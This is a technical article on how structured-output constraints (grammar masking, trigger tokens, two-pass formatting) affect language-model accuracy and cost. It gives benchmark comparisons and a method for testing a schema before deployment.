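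A prompt can't guarantee that the final part is valid. CRANE, the decoding method from Banerjee and colleagues, adds a grammar that switches on and off:

1. The model writes freely, after instructions and examples that teach it to put formulas between << and >>.
2. After each token, the software checks whether the current stretch of text contains <<.
3. If it does, the decoder masks every token that the formula grammar forbids.
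4. When the model writes >>, the mask comes off and the software starts looking for the next <<.

The grammar can switch on several times, because models also use these marks for intermediate calculations. On grade-school math problems with variables in place of numbers, CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than free reasoning across nine models, with an average gain of 5 points.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 32.0% to 46.3% on FOLIO, where models translate English arguments into formal logic. Most of this gain came from fixing syntax. The share of translations that a logic program could parse rose from 57% to 86%, while accuracy among those translations stayed close to 55%.

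CRANE can go wrong if the model never writes the marks or if the grammar interferes with intermediate steps. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out that CRANE's grammar did not allow a rounding function that some problems needed. Their method, In-Writing, leaves all the reasoning unconstrained and turns the grammar on once, when the model produces a trigger token.

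The choice of trigger is important. An opening brace seems natural because JSON starts with one, but braces also appear in mathematical notation, so the grammar can cut the reasoning short. It is safer to use the token with which the model ends its response. When the model tries to stop, the software withholds that token and makes it write the JSON answer first. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent:

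| Model | Reasoning inside masked JSON | Two passes | Trigger: brace or end | Trigger: end only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.2 | 89.8 | 79.1 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6 | 90.2 | 65.8 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.7 | 92.1 | 61.9 | 93.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 46.7 | 81.8 | 69.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 48.9 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

Using the end token alone raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by more than 31 points. But on the task of joining last letters, Qwen3-8B did better when it reasoned inside JSON, scoring 78.4% compared with 74.0% with the trigger.

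Nguyen and colleagues report gains of up to 27% over free-form generation, but these gains come from making answers easier to extract. The free-form and triggered responses contain the same reasoning, but the free-form grader only accepted answers that followed set phrases such as "answer is:". On GSM8K, it could extract answers from 71% of Qwen3-4B's free-form responses. The model scored 62.7%, so about 88% of the extracted answers were right. With the trigger, every answer could be extracted, and the model scored 88.8%.

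Their comparison with CRANE has a similar problem. In-Writing scored up to 32 points higher, but Nguyen and colleagues graded their own results by hand and treated different kinds of division and rounding as equivalent. They took CRANE's scores from Banerjee and colleagues, who used a program to check whether formulas were mathematically equivalent. Some of the difference may come from the more lenient grading.

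### What the formatting step can get wrong

The second pass can lose an answer that the first pass found. Qwen3-8B solved 63.1% of ZebraLogic puzzles in free form. When Lee and colleagues had it rewrite those answers in LaTeX from a prompt that contained only the grammar, accuracy fell by 36.3 points, slightly more than when it answered in LaTeX directly. With examples in the prompt instead of the grammar, accuracy rose by 4.5 points. Similarly, OLMo 3.1 32B's two-pass accuracy in XML on MATH-500, with thinking on, fell by 15.7 points with the grammar in the second prompt and rose by 2.1 with examples. A developer should test the second prompt as carefully as the first.

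A second model can also add unwanted words. On the 49-disease diagnosis task, Gemma2-9B scored 22.9% with two passes and 50.1% with the end trigger. Nguyen and colleagues found that the second model sometimes named the right disease but put a conversational phrase before it, which made the answer harder to extract.

With a trigger, the structured answer can contradict the reasoning before it. In one GSM8K response, the model concluded that the answer was $52,500 and then wrote "52" in the JSON field. The grammar may have blocked the comma, as in Geng and colleagues' example of 89,000. In another response, the reasoning ended in 0 and the JSON field contained 30. All four numbers were wrong, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the contradictions. Such failures seem uncommon on this benchmark. With the end trigger, models missed between 0.2% and 1.9% of the questions they got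 right with two passes, depending on the model.

A correct final answer can also contradict the reasoning before it. Nguyen and colleagues found that the formatting step sometimes corrected a model's answer by removing stray hyphens or spaces. This helps the user, but if the step changes the substance of an answer, the reasoning no longer explains it. A program can compare the last answer in the free text with the structured one and send mismatches for review.

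### The price of a second call

Suppose a question takes 200 tokens, the reasoning 600, the JSON answer 20 and the format instructions 100. Suppose also that an output token costs five times as much as an input token. A second call has to read the question, the reasoning and the instructions, which adds 900 input tokens:

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost, in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
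| One pass, with JSON after the reasoning | 200 | 620 | 3,300 |
| Two passes, with only the answer in JSON | 1,100 | 620 | 4,200 |
| Two passes, with the reasoning copied into JSON | 1,100 | 1,220 | 7,200 |

The second method processes about twice as many tokens as the first but costs only 27% more, because most of the extra tokens are input. The third method, which copies the reasoning into a JSON field, costs 2.2 times as much as the first and takes nearly twice as long, since a model writes its output one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, the first method takes about 6 seconds, the second a little over 6 plus the time needed to start another call, and the third about 12.

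A smaller model can do the second pass with less compute. Reddy and colleagues' figures imply that a 7-billion-parameter model paired with a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored about 91% on GSM8K, the same as the larger model doing both steps.

A trigger avoids the second call. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B used 167 tokens per GSM8K question in free form and 187 with the end trigger. But using a trigger requires control of the decoder, which most commercial APIs don't give developers. Their practical options are a thinking mode, a second call, or an interface that lets the model write before it submits its answer. Fan reports that Claude's API allows text before a function call, and Haiku scored 88% that way, about the same as in free form.

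### A test before deployment

Developers can't determine from published results how much a particular schema will reduce accuracy on a particular task, but they can measure it with a small experiment. The experiment needs at least two conditions: the intended format and a free-form baseline that asks for the same content. If the schema requires a list of assumptions and a check of each step, the baseline should ask for both in prose. A third condition, in which the model reasons first and formats afterwards, shows whether separating the two would help.

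The questions should come from the real task and include many that the model sometimes gets wrong, because easy questions can hide a loss of accuracy, as GSM8K did in Fan's tests.

Every condition should use the same questions, so that the developer can count how many answers the format changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If 12% of answers change in either direction, fewer than 100 questions are usually enough to detect a 10-point loss, but detecting a 3-point loss takes about 1,000. Running each question several times reduces the number of questions needed.

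The developer should count truncated responses separately. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, changing only the output limit. With 256 tokens, the model scored 51.6% and the limit cut off 59% of its responses. With 512 tokens it scored 92.0%, and with 1,024 it scored 93.2%, with almost none cut off. A low limit does more harm when thinking is on. At 256 tokens, the thinking trace used up the whole limit and accuracy was 8.4%. The developer should raise the limit until truncation almost disappears in every condition, then compare accuracy.

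Parse failures need a separate count too. Verma graded one fixed set of responses with three different answer-extraction rules and got scores from 54.6% to 90.4%. Saving the raw responses makes it possible to regrade them later. A hypothetical test with 400 questions might give these counts:

| Outcome | Free form | Required format |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 280 | 252 |
| Finished and readable, but wrong | 108 | 116 |
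| Cut off at the token limit | 8 | 28 |
| Finished, but unreadable | 4 | 4 |

The format seems to lower accuracy by 7 points, but as many as 5 of those could come from the 20 additional truncated responses. A higher token limit is therefore the first thing to try. If the loss disappears, the developer doesn't need a second call.

The result applies only to the system tested. A model can behave differently later even if its name stays the same, as Sonnet did under Fan's heavy schema. Serving software can also affect the result. Verma cites a survey in which one model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five serving programs. A developer should therefore repeat the test with the same questions whenever the model version, schema, thinking setting or serving software changes, and occasionally even when none of these has visibly changed.
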